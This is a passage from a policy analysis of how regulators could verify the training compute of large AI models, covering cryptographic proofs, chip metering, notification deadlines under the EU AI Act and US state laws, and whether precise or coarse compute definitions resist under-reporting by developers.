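A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. To prove a training run, the developer first commits to a model and a dataset, in a way similar to publishing their hashes. It then proves that each training step followed correctly from the one before. If the proof also fixes the model's size, the amount of data per step and the number of steps, the verifier can calculate the compute for those steps without seeing the parameters or the data.

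Cryptographic proofs of training are fast to verify but very slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, and the largest model for which it lists a proof of the training process is an image model with 10.1 million parameters, about 1/40,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Kaizen, the system used, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step and 0.13 seconds to verify it. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take 2.8 years.

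Liang and colleagues' own system is much faster. They estimate that it would take 131 seconds to produce the main parts of a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. They got this figure by adding measurements and estimates for separate operations, not by timing a complete proof. But the system proves that a finished model achieves a certain result on a test chosen after the developer has committed to the model. The proof leaves out the training steps, so it can't verify training compute.

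Methods that need less computation than a full cryptographic proof require more trust or give less certainty. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that trusted hardware is fast but requires trusting the company that made it, while repeating parts of the training gives only statistical evidence. A full cryptographic proof of training would avoid both problems, but it would cover only the run it describes. It wouldn't rule out other runs by the developer or show how much compute went into generating the dataset.

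### Which definition each method could serve

| Method | What it could establish | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and chip inspections | That a chip took part in a particular run | Finding undeclared training runs under any of the laws |
| Signed operation counts | An upper limit on the work behind a model, if all its inputs are in the record | Ruling out a threshold crossing; California's count, if recomputation counts |
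| Workload receipts | What each job did and how much it computed | The European cumulative count, with data records |
| Compute accounting | That the known chips had no room for another large run | Finding undeclared runs under any of the laws |
| Repeated training stages | That the transcript is likely to be genuine | The training part of any count |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | That the declared steps produced the model | The training part of any count |

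The earlier example of one run with several totals shows why the European count is the hardest. Signed counters would give only the project's total, 16.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Receipts could separate training from synthetic data, evaluations and failed experiments, and a checked transcript could show how much of the training work was recomputation.

To reach the European total of 10.5 × 10^24, the verifier also has to include the samples the developer discarded. Chips can count the operations that produced those samples, but the counts alone don't show whether discarded data "contributed" to a model. The verifier also needs to know how the team selected its samples and whether it abandoned the whole dataset.

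Petrie and Aarne's method for adding up counts has the same limitation. If one chip generates 100 samples and sends on the best ten, its entry includes the work on all 100. But if another chip generates only rejected samples and sends nothing, its work never reaches the model's list, a possible exception that Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote. The Commission's guidelines would count the discarded samples in both cases, so the chip record could be too low even if every signature were valid.

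### How close these methods are to use

Signed software measurements are already available on Blackwell chips, but the methods that would verify compute are much less mature. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated on-chip metering and proof of training as still requiring research and development, which on its scale means plausible but without a working prototype. Kaizen is a prototype for a small image model, but not for the large models these laws cover.

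The same paper cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. That makes five and a half to eight years in total.

Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about adapting existing chips. They mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, and think their full system could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy to add through new firmware or extra parts. Building it into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin serious work, including the time for older chips to become uncompetitive for the most advanced models. Even if manufacturers had begun in April 2025, when the report came out, the process wouldn't be complete before late 2028.

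These estimates assume that someone pays for the work and that chip companies cooperate. Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million for an outside project, but major data centres would still have to install the result.

### Surveillance, security and exports

Chips that report on their own use could give governments a new means of surveillance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that careless designs could infringe people's privacy and suppress legitimate activities. Companies may also worry about exposing trade secrets. A system could reduce these risks by reporting only whether a model is below a threshold and by exempting small clusters, though inspectors investigating a suspicious result would need more detail.

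The chips are hard to secure because the party under inspection owns them. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a worse case, in which both the chip's firmware and the computer controlling it may be compromised, so no reading can be trusted. The manufacturer is another weak point because a verifier relies on its keys and designs.

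Chips that can prove how their owners use them might reduce the need for export controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments could allow more sales if they could monitor use, but concede that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls. Some proposals also include location checks or licences that expire, which could let a government disable chips abroad, so foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid such chips.

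Petrie and Aarne say that visible evidence of tampering is enough to verify claims about past chip use, such as a compute figure. They say a mechanism to disable the chip is needed only for guarantees about future use.

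## How long does each check take?

A regulator that learns in October that a model crossed a threshold in March can still fine the developer, but it has lost the chance to prepare before the model's release. The lag between the crossing and an official response has four parts:

- the time until the developer knows that the model has crossed the threshold, or will cross it;
- the time until the developer must report this;
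- the time until someone else can check the figure;
- the time until an authority can act on the result.

A developer that plans a large run knows about the crossing before it happens. Outsiders may learn of it months after the release.

### When the developer knows

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a large model into six "knowledge points". At each successive point, the developer knows more about the final compute total and a regulator has less time to prepare.

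| Knowledge point | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute it could use |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data and a preliminary plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Settings tested in small trial runs |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
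| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of speed and utilisation |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final total for the run |

They recommend notification at the point of resource commitment, when the estimate is reliable but the developer hasn't spent most of the compute, but they give three different timings for this early notice. In the table, resource commitment comes between a few days and two weeks before training. In the summary, they write that developers typically have enough certainty one to three weeks before training, but they also recommend notification when developers finalise their compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks" before.

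The difference matters because the law gives the developer another two weeks to notify. A developer that commits its chips four weeks before training must notify two weeks before the start, while one that commits them three days before can wait until day 11 of the run. Erben and colleagues based their timings on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees, so a regulator should treat the timings as rough guides.

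### The European two-week rule

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The two weeks start on the next working day.

The Act doesn't define "known". In its guidelines, the European Commission expects developers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run and to notify if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It bases this on Recital 112, which reasons that developers allocate computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer may also have to notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition, which is a lower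 standard than knowing that it will.

The Commission has the better argument on timing, since a duty to report what "will" happen would make little sense if it began only at release. A developer could still object that planning a run isn't the same as knowing it will finish, because runs fail and companies cancel them. It could also argue that a company that hasn't decided on a release has nothing to notify yet, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. How likely the crossing must be is also open to dispute under the current wording, and Erben and colleagues want the Commission to define "reasonable certainty".

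How much this dispute matters depends on the size of the run. Suppose two developers each train for 120 days at a steady rate and commit their chips ten days before the start. Ignoring weekends, the deadlines would be:

| Planned total | Crosses 10^25 FLOP | Deadline if the developer knows at commitment | Deadline if the duty starts at the crossing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Day 6 | Day 4 | Day 20 |
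| 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Day 109 | Day 4 | Day 123 |

Winning the argument would gain the Commission 16 days for the larger run and almost four months for the smaller one, because notification of the smaller run could otherwise arrive after training had ended. The smaller run's developer can also more plausibly claim that it wasn't sure.

A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission later discovers a model that the developer failed to report, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, although they may go unenforced until the discovery.

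### Older models and August 2027

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission expected providers with models already in training or planned for release when the duties began to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August 2025, although it couldn't impose a fine until August 2026.

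The extra time covers an older model's whole lifecycle, including later updates by the same developer. A model released in June 2025 that crosses 10^25 FLOP through an update in 2026 can apparently keep the 2027 deadline, while a competitor that starts a new pre-training run in 2026 gets two weeks.

By August 2027, a checker may need records from a run that ended in 2023 or earlier, and many of them may be gone.

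### American deadlines

The American state laws use other events to set their deadlines. None of the events below is the crossing of 10^26 operations itself.

| Law | Event | Developer's duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release of a new frontier model | Publish a report on the model by the time of release | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
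| California SB 53 | Internal use of models by a large developer | Send the state a summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | Report within 72 hours of determining that it occurred | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Completion of a large developer's yearly audit | Publish the report within 30 days | 2028 |

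A company can be a frontier developer under California's law as soon as it starts a training run, but it might not publish anything about that model until release. In the larger example above, the run would cross California's threshold on day 60. If the company released the model on day 165, the public report could appear 105 days after the run crossed the threshold.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a federal rule under Executive Order 14110 that would have given earlier notice. Each quarter, a company would have had to report if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days. A company that made a plan just after one report could have waited about three months to disclose it, but the six-month forecast would still have revealed many runs before they began. The department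 hadn't issued a final rule when the order ended.

### How long outside estimates take

Outsiders usually start estimating a model's compute when the developer releases the model. How soon they can produce a useful figure depends mostly on what the developer publishes.

| Model | Release | When useful information appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Meta published the inputs with the model | None |
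| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | DeepSeek published the inputs with the model | Almost none |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | SemiAnalysis published secondhand details of the hardware and training in July 2023 | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek gave details of R1's hardware and training costs with its *Nature* paper in September 2025 | About 8 months |

These four cases don't give a reliable average, but they show that the arithmetic takes little time. Anyone could calculate Llama's total compute on the day of release, while GPT-4's remained uncertain even after the hardware details appeared. For some models, no one knows when a check will be possible.

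Less direct evidence can arrive much sooner. Researchers may see a data centre under construction months before anyone trains a model there, and benchmark scores come within days of a release.

### When the Commission can act

After receiving evidence, the Commission has to question the developer, assess the answers and hear the developer's defence. Each request for information has its own deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act sets no standard period for answering one.

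On 11 October 2026, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, six or seven weeks after the AI Office sent its first requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Staffing also limits the pace of checks. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission had proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Requesting logs from 30 companies could occupy the compliance team for a long time.

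The AI Office has a shorter deadline for alerts from the scientific panel. It must process a complete alert within two weeks, though it can first ask the panel for more information, according to SpringLex's unofficial copy of the rule, *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before imposing a fine. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. A missing compute notification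 probably wouldn't show that urgency without evidence that the model was dangerous.

The Commission has much longer to impose a fine:

- It has five years from the day of the breach. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends.
- A request for information, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years.
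- The limit is normally ten years in total, plus any time during which the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.
- Once a decision to impose a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to enforce it, though collection efforts can restart that period.

A failure to notify looks like a continuing breach, so the first five years might not start until the developer sends the notification. A false answer to a request is easier to treat as a single event. In either case, the developer may have deleted its detailed logs long before the power to fine ends.

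### One run on each checker's calendar

This table uses the larger run from the earlier example. The developer rents about 49,000 H100s, runs them at 40% utilisation and performs 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days of pre-training. It then spends 45 days on post-training and tests, and releases the model on day 165. The later dates in the table depend on assumptions about how fast each checker works.

| Checker | First evidence | Better evidence |
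|---|---|---|
| Developer | Day −10: forecast at resource commitment | Day 165: final total at release |
| European Commission | Day 4: notification with a forecast | Day 186: measured figures, if it asks at release and allows three weeks |
| Auditor already inside the company | Day 0: job records as the work happens | Day 195: reconciled total, after a month's work |
| Auditor who visits once a year | Up to day 530: access to records | Up to day 560: report, after another 30 days |
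| Cloud provider | Day 6: estimated work on the cluster passes 10^25 FLOP | Day 165: upper limit for everything on the cluster |
| Whistleblower | Day 4, if the notification is false | No fixed date |
| California authorities | Day 165: public report without a required compute figure | After an investigation, if one begins |
| Outside researchers | Day 165: access to the model and its scores | Day 283: hardware details, if they take as long as GPT-4's |
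| Verifier with signed chip records, once they exist | Day 6: count passes 10^25 FLOP | Day 165: total from all reporting chips |

The early dates for the cloud provider and the auditor inside the company show only what is technically possible, because the Commission can't demand the cloud provider's records and current agreements don't clearly let auditors read job records.

Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead on its capability index lasted a median of about seven weeks. If this model took the lead at release and kept it for that long, its lead would end on day 214. The Commission's measured figures and the embedded auditor's total would arrive by then. The outside estimate would come ten weeks later, and the yearly auditor might arrive after several newer models had led the index.

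Legal action based on the outside estimate would take even longer. Suppose the scientific panel sends an alert on day 283, the AI Office takes two weeks to process it, and the developer gets three weeks to answer a request. If the Commission then issued preliminary findings at once, a reply 21 days later would arrive on day 339, almost six months after release. This timeline includes no time to analyse the answers or write the findings.

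A late check can be worth making because a model can still cause harm after better models overtake it, and companies may use it for years. But a regulator cannot use a late result to prepare for the model's release.

### Forecasts and final figures

If a developer notifies the Commission early, the compute figure it reports is less certain because it is a forecast. For the larger run, the forecast would arrive on day 4, when the developer had used about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the model was still below the European threshold. The Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, but the forecast may be less accurate than that.

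Final figures are much easier to check, but checking them can't change how the developer uses the compute. Erben and colleagues would collect both forecasts and final figures by asking for a notification before training, a more detailed submission after it, and another when the model is final. This seems the best compromise, because a regulator could compare the forecast with the result and ask the developer to explain a large difference. But Article 52 requires only one notification, so the Commission would have to ask for the later figures.

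The best time for the forecast also depends on what the regulator plans to do with it. If preparing a model evaluation takes four weeks, Erben and colleagues suggest notification at least four weeks before the model is complete. In the larger example, even a notification on day 20 would leave 100 days before pre-training ended. In the smaller one, a notification on day 123 would leave only the post-training period.

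### Training without a clear end

Some developers may replace separate large training runs with continuous updates. Compute would then accumulate with no end date at which to calculate a total. Large-scale post-training creates a similar problem, because a developer that reuses an existing architecture can skip some planning stages and cross a threshold with less warning.

Suppose a model has used 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and each monthly update adds 0.3 × 10^24. The seventh update would bring the total to 10.1 × 10^24, above the European threshold. A developer that approves a year of updates at once knows from the start that the model will cross the threshold. A developer that does the same work but approves each update separately can say it learned of the crossing only when it approved the seventh.

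Erben and colleagues suggest requiring a developer to notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. With a 12-month period, the developer in the example would have to notify at the start. With a six-month period, it would have to notify after the first update, when the forecast reached 10.1 × 10^24. The rule would also need to cover developers that avoid long-term commitments, for example by requiring a forecast based on their recent rate of compute use.

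A checker could then verify the running total on fixed dates. With quarterly checks, this model would add 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP between checks, so it could cross the threshold before the next check if its verified total were above 9.1 × 10^24.

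## When is a precise definition worse than a coarse one?

A precise definition of training compute does worse than a coarse one when developers can misapply it unnoticed and a cruder test, which someone else can check, would misclassify fewer models. The argument runs like this:

1. A finer definition fits the law's target better, as long as everyone applies it correctly.
2. Applying it requires facts that only the developer holds, such as why a team threw away a dataset.
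3. A developer near the threshold gains by reading those facts in its own favour.
4. The classifications that result can therefore be less accurate than those of a cruder test.

A precise definition can be worse than a coarse one, but whether it is depends on how many developers deliberately distort their figures, how often someone catches them, and how many errors the coarser test produces.

### Precise, coarse and vague

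In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the legal scholar Colin Diver names three qualities of a good rule. A rule is transparent if everyone agrees on what its words mean, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the rulemaker wanted.

Diver's example is a rule for when airline pilots must stop flying. An age limit of 60 is clear, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the purpose, but people will disagree about whom it covers. Long tables of age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to define which 60-year-olds are fit enough.

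A limit on all the operations a cluster performs resembles the age limit. The European list of included and excluded activities is closer to the tables, though its general rule of counting whatever contributed to the model's capabilities is somewhat vague, like "unreasonable risk". Diver observes that making a rule more transparent may replace mistakes in applying it with mistakes in the rule itself. The case for a coarse compute test assumes that the mistakes in the rule will be fewer than the mistakes in application they replace.

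A short rule can still be hard to check. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is fixed. A rule's content is fixed before people act, while an official or a court decides a standard's content afterwards, when judging what they did. California's wording on training compute is brief, but on recomputation and synthetic data it works like a standard, since nobody will know how it applies to them until the attorney general or a court decides. A coarse test helps verification only if the law fixes it in advance and ties it to records that someone other than the developer holds.

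### Does a finer count fit the target better?

The European count fits the idea of "computation that improved the model" better than a cluster's total does. In the earlier example of one run with four totals, the project used 16.0 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 5.5 × 10^24 falls outside the European definition. But the law is meant to address risk, and training compute is only a rough indicator of risk.

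*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, two months of progress covers the gap between 9.0 and 10.5, the totals under the two rival European definitions, and less than six months covers the gap between 10.5 and 16.0. Two models with identical counts, trained a year apart, may therefore differ in capability by more than the gap between 9.0 and 16.0 would suggest.

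Post-training also raises doubt about how well a compute total reflects a model's capabilities. According to the same article, current methods can improve capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, while using far less, so adding those operations to the total one for one understates their effect. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the known scaling laws describe pre-training and because developers fine-tune the same model many times. They also thought fine-tuning compute was too small to matter, which has become harder to maintain since DeepSeek's R1. They don't consider the exact method of measurement critical either, since the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year.

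The finer definition fits better, but the gain is small for most models. It is largest when developers differ widely in how much computing they do besides training.

### Facts that only the developer holds

Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable and verifiable facts, as Oliver Hart and John Moore did in their 1988 work on incomplete contracts. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court. If a client and a builder both know that the work is shoddy but neither can prove it, a contract that makes payment depend on quality is hard to enforce.

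A compute definition can depend on facts of either kind, and on some that the regulator can't even observe:

- For rented hardware, chip-hours are verifiable, because the cloud provider has its own record.
- Anyone with access to the weights can verify the number of parameters.
- Only the developer's staff know whether they rejected 90 samples in order to find the best ten or because the experiment had failed. A court would have to reconstruct their reasons from messages and logs.

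Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, considers a similar situation, in which people know the details of their own conduct but the state finds them costly to learn. He concludes that finer rules may or may not be worthwhile. The state pays for the extra inquiry in every case, even when the added detail changed nobody's behaviour. If officials don't apply the finer distinction when they enforce the law, people will act much as if it didn't exist.

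Kaplow adds, citing work by Spier, that a more precise rule can make disputes harder to settle, because the outcome may depend on information that only one side has. For example, a developer knows why it discarded its samples but a regulator has to guess, so they will probably value the same case differently.

The revoked American executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. This finer category aimed the rule at a specific danger, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that verifying how much biological data a developer used may be technically difficult.

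A definition can still be detailed, as long as an auditor can check the details against the available records. The European exclusion of recomputation is quite technical, but an auditor can test it with the training configuration and a trace of one training step. The exclusion of failed experiments is much harder to test, even though it takes only two words, because it depends on what the team was trying to do and what it later did with the results.

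### What a developer gains by shading the count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* expects that companies might find "creative ways" to account for compute and avoid stricter rules. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive to design models that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. Kaplow argues that self-reporting saves money when people know far more about their conduct than the government does, but that under more precise rules some of them will study the details only to work out how best to report what they did. These are all predictions, and none of the three works documents a developer understating its count under a compute law.

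Suppose a developer saves €5 million by reporting a figure below the threshold, because it avoids evaluations, security work and delay. If the fine is €15 million, the most the AI Act allows for a company with a modest turnover, under-reporting would pay whenever the chance of being fined is less than one in three.

| Chance of being fined | Expected fine | Compared with the €5 million gain |
|---:|---:|---|
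| 5% | €0.75 million | Under-reporting pays |
| 33% | €5 million | Break-even |
| 80% | €12 million | Under-reporting doesn't pay |

The percentages are illustrative. The chance of being caught might be 5% for a claim that only an insider could disprove, and 80% for a claim that contradicts a cloud provider's invoice. If a developer that gets caught also has to pay for the duties it avoided, the break-even chance of being caught falls to 25%.

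Diver notes that deterrence depends on the chances of both detection and conviction. Suppose a coarse test gives the regulator an 80% chance of noticing a low figure, but its wording is so unclear that the regulator wins only 40% of such cases. The chance of a fine is then 32% and the expected fine is €4.8 million, slightly less than the gain. A vague coarse test can therefore fail to deter, even when the facts are easy to find.

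A higher fine could make up for poor detection. At a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed €100 million. The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, which reaches that amount for a company with a turnover of about €3.3 billion. The richest developers may therefore have good reason to report accurately even if detection is unlikely, provided they expect the Commission to impose a fine near the maximum.

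Companies that already evaluate and secure several larger models also gain little by keeping one more below the threshold. The temptation to stay below it is strongest for a smaller company whose first large model comes out near 10^25 FLOP.

The calculation treats under-reporting as an offence, but interpreting the definition in one's own favour may not be one. Article 101 of the Act permits fines for intentional or negligent breaches. A developer that invents a token count plainly acts with intent, but one that classifies its discarded samples as a failed experiment, gets 9.15 × 10^24 FLOP and records its reasons can argue that it was neither dishonest nor careless. Its expected fine could be close to zero even if the Commission learns every fact.

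### When the cruder test makes fewer mistakes

The coarse alternative is a limit on all the operations in a developer's project, whatever their purpose. Four firms illustrate this limit, with compute given in units of 10^24 FLOP. Firm A is the developer from the earlier example. Firm B uses 4.0 for training and 9.0 for experiments.

| Firm | European count | Other work | Total | Coarse limit of 10 | Coarse limit of 15 |
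|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 5.5 | 16.0 | Correctly covered | Correctly covered |
| B | 4.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 | False alarm | Correctly left out |
| C | 12.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 | Correctly covered | Missed |
| D | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | False alarm | False alarm |

If A and B were the only firms, a limit of 15 on total compute would be ideal. It removes the false alarm for B and still covers A. A can no longer escape by relabelling its discarded samples, because they count toward the total under any label. But C trains efficiently enough to fall below the limit, although training its model took more compute than training A's, while D runs so many experiments that it stays above the limit. No single limit can cover C and leave out D, because D's total is higher. A coarse limit works well only if the ratio of total compute to training compute is similar across developers.

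That ratio probably varies a lot. Epoch AI estimates that all of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about ten times as much as the final training runs. The ratio for A is about 1.5.

Whether the coarse test is still better depends on how badly developers apply the precise one. Suppose 20 models lie near the threshold, ten above it by the European count and ten below. Six of the ten developers above it report a figure below. If the regulator catches 5% of those six, it misses 5.7 models on average. A coarse test that wrongly covers two models and misses one makes three mistakes. The precise definition does better only if the regulator catches more than half of the low figures. If missing a model is three times as bad as wrongly covering one, the regulator has to catch at least 72% of the low figures. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them for AI developers, but a regulator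 would need to know them to choose between the tests.

The coarse total also has to be checkable in practice. In the earlier invoice example, the billed hours pointed to 20.5, not 16.0, and the Commission can't demand even those hours from a cloud provider. The 80% in the enforcement sum is what a coarse test could achieve with better access to evidence than the Commission has today.

A cluster total also combines all the training a company does there, while the AI Act's duties apply to individual models. A company that trains two unrelated models with 6.0 each would exceed a limit of 10, although neither model does. Conversely, a company that uses 2.0 to improve a licensed model would stay well under the limit on its own cluster, even though the model's original training took 20.0.

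### How arms-control treaties counted warheads

Governments have accepted crude counts before because they could check them. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's warheads, but warheads are small and a satellite can't see inside a missile. The SALT I agreement of 1972 therefore limited launchers (missile silos and submarine launch tubes), which satellites could count.

Launchers became a poor measure once a single missile could carry several warheads to different targets. Under SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, if a country had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. START I, signed in 1991, attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten and an American Minuteman III as three. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted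 as one warhead, although it could carry many bombs.

New START, signed in 2010, made the count finer where inspections could support it, by counting the warheads actually on each deployed missile. By then the United States and Russia had years of experience with on-site inspections, and inspectors could select a missile and compare its warheads with the declared number. The treaty still counted each bomber as one warhead.

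A similar rule for chips would assign each type a fixed amount of work per hour. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become about 7 million H100-hours. Developers and regulators would no longer argue about utilisation or recomputation. But a developer that reached 55% utilisation could perform nearly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP within the limit, and one that used 8-bit numbers could perform even more.

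The comparison with missiles fails in several ways:

- A missile can carry only so many warheads, while a chip's total grows for as long as it runs. A checker needs to know the hours as well as the number of chips.
- A launcher exists to launch missiles. A cluster may spend most of its time answering users, so an attributed figure can count work that trained nothing.
- A silo stays where it is. A developer can rent chips abroad for three months and then leave.
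- The treaties limited national totals, and each government accepted a crude count of its own forces in return for the same count of the other side's. An overcount used up some room under a ceiling. A company that a coarse test wrongly covers gets duties that its competitors avoid, and nothing in return.

### What precision protects

American administrative law has long favored precise rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to state in rules, as far as feasible, how it decides when companies must register, and made similar recommendations on immigration, parole and banking.

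One reason is legal certainty. A separate economic analysis, also called *Rules versus Standards*, describes firms that have to invest before they know the final requirement. Some do more than necessary and waste money, while others do too little and have to pay for changes later. A developer can't change a finished training run, so if it learns afterwards that discarded samples count toward the compute threshold, it already has a model above that threshold.

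The same analysis identifies a risk in setting requirements case by case. A firm that is large relative to its market may deliberately do too little to comply now, so that the regulator sees high compliance costs and sets an easier requirement later. Only a few companies train the largest models, so any of them could try this.

The need for certainty is mostly a reason to avoid vague definitions, and a simple limit on total operations is at least as clear as a long list of exclusions. The simple limit is harder to plan for, though, because a developer can calculate the operations in its main training run in advance but can't know how many experiments will fail. A firm in B's position could cross a coarse limit in November because more experiments than expected failed in October.

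Fairness to such firms is a stronger reason for a precise definition. A coarse total counts failed experiments, which add nothing to a model's danger, and a company new to the field may need more of them than an established one. It also counts evaluations and red-teaming. If a developer's total were 10.3 against a limit of 10, and 0.5 of that was planned safety testing, the developer could get under the limit by cancelling the tests. The European exclusion for evaluations removes that incentive.

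Precise definitions can also reduce the incentive to move work into categories that don't count. A law that counted only pre-training would reward a developer for doing more through reinforcement learning or synthetic data, whereas the European list counts both. Kaplow argues similarly that a more complex tax regime can save money overall if it discourages people from arranging their affairs around a simple rule. A limit on everything a cluster does would remove the incentive to relabel work, but it would reward a developer for moving the work to another cluster.

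Diver's framework gives some support to each side. He would expect very transparent rules for offences that are easy to conceal, such as dangerous transport of chemicals or overfishing, and a false compute figure is easy to conceal. But he also thinks congruence should weigh more in licensing decisions, which predict future conduct in a small number of important cases. A compute threshold similarly predicts which models need scrutiny. With only tens of models near or above the threshold, a regulator could examine each one.

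### Compromises that keep some of both

#### A coarse trigger with a right to rebut

A law could presume that it covers any developer whose total exceeds 10, unless the developer proves that its precise count is lower. B would have to show that at least 3.0 of its 9.0 was experiments, which job records should make easy. D would have to show the same for 6.0 of its 12.0. C would have no grounds to rebut the presumption. A would need exclusions of 6.0 but could honestly claim only 5.5. If all four firms present honest evidence, the law would classify each correctly.

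The main advantage of a right to rebut is that it puts the burden of proof on the party with the records. Under the present European rules, a missing log makes it harder for the Commission to prove that a model crossed the threshold. With a right to rebut, a missing log would hurt the developer, giving it a reason to keep its records. The extra inquiry would also happen only where a developer thought it worth the expense, which answers part of Kaplow's objection to fine distinctions.

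A could still claim that its discarded samples were a failed experiment, which would reopen the dispute over definitions. But the regulator would know about the model and could see the records behind the claim. Diver warns that handling requests for exceptions can use up much of what a simple rule saves, and a small firm might find proof too expensive and accept duties it doesn't owe.

Once the precise count of a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk, though this doesn't change the count. Heim and Koessler support a similar sequence for safety measures, which regulators could first require because of a model's compute and then remove if they prove unnecessary. Erben and colleagues' wording achieves part of the same effect by counting training computation by default, so a developer in doubt has to find an exclusion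 that applies.

#### Two figures in one declaration

Erben and colleagues recommend dual reporting, which compares two estimates of the same run. A declaration could also give a gross total for all the work, list each deduction separately, and give the net figure after exclusions. A would report 16.0 gross. To reach 9.15 net, it would have to show deductions of 6.85, or 43% of the total, and a regulator could ask about the largest or most unusual ones.

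This would take little extra work, because a developer that applies the exclusions properly has to calculate them anyway. A cloud provider or auditor could compare the gross total with the hours. A developer could still put real training under "experiments", but the false entry would be specific and harder to defend as a matter of interpretation.

#### A band below the threshold

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests starting some oversight at a lower threshold, as a safety buffer to allow for later improvements to a model. A buffer could also allow for uncertain counts. With the Commission's 30% margin, a reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP may mean a true total above 10^25. Developers who report totals between those figures could have a lighter duty, such as keeping their logs and accepting an audit.

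A would be in that band with 9.15. To fall below it, A would have to exclude at least 2.8, almost twice its entire synthetic data generation of 1.5, and no plausible reading of the guidelines would allow it to exclude that much.

A band also has a lower edge, but crossing it costs a company much less. If the lighter duty costs €0.5 million, a 5% chance of a €15 million fine is enough to deter under-reporting, because the expected fine of €0.75 million exceeds the gain. Splitting one large step in the duties into two smaller ones can make reporting more honest even if detection doesn't improve. But it also brings more companies under some supervision, including some whose models will never reach the threshold.

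### Tests based on capacity, spending or revenue

Other coarse tests leave operations aside and use something that an accountant or inspector already knows how to check.

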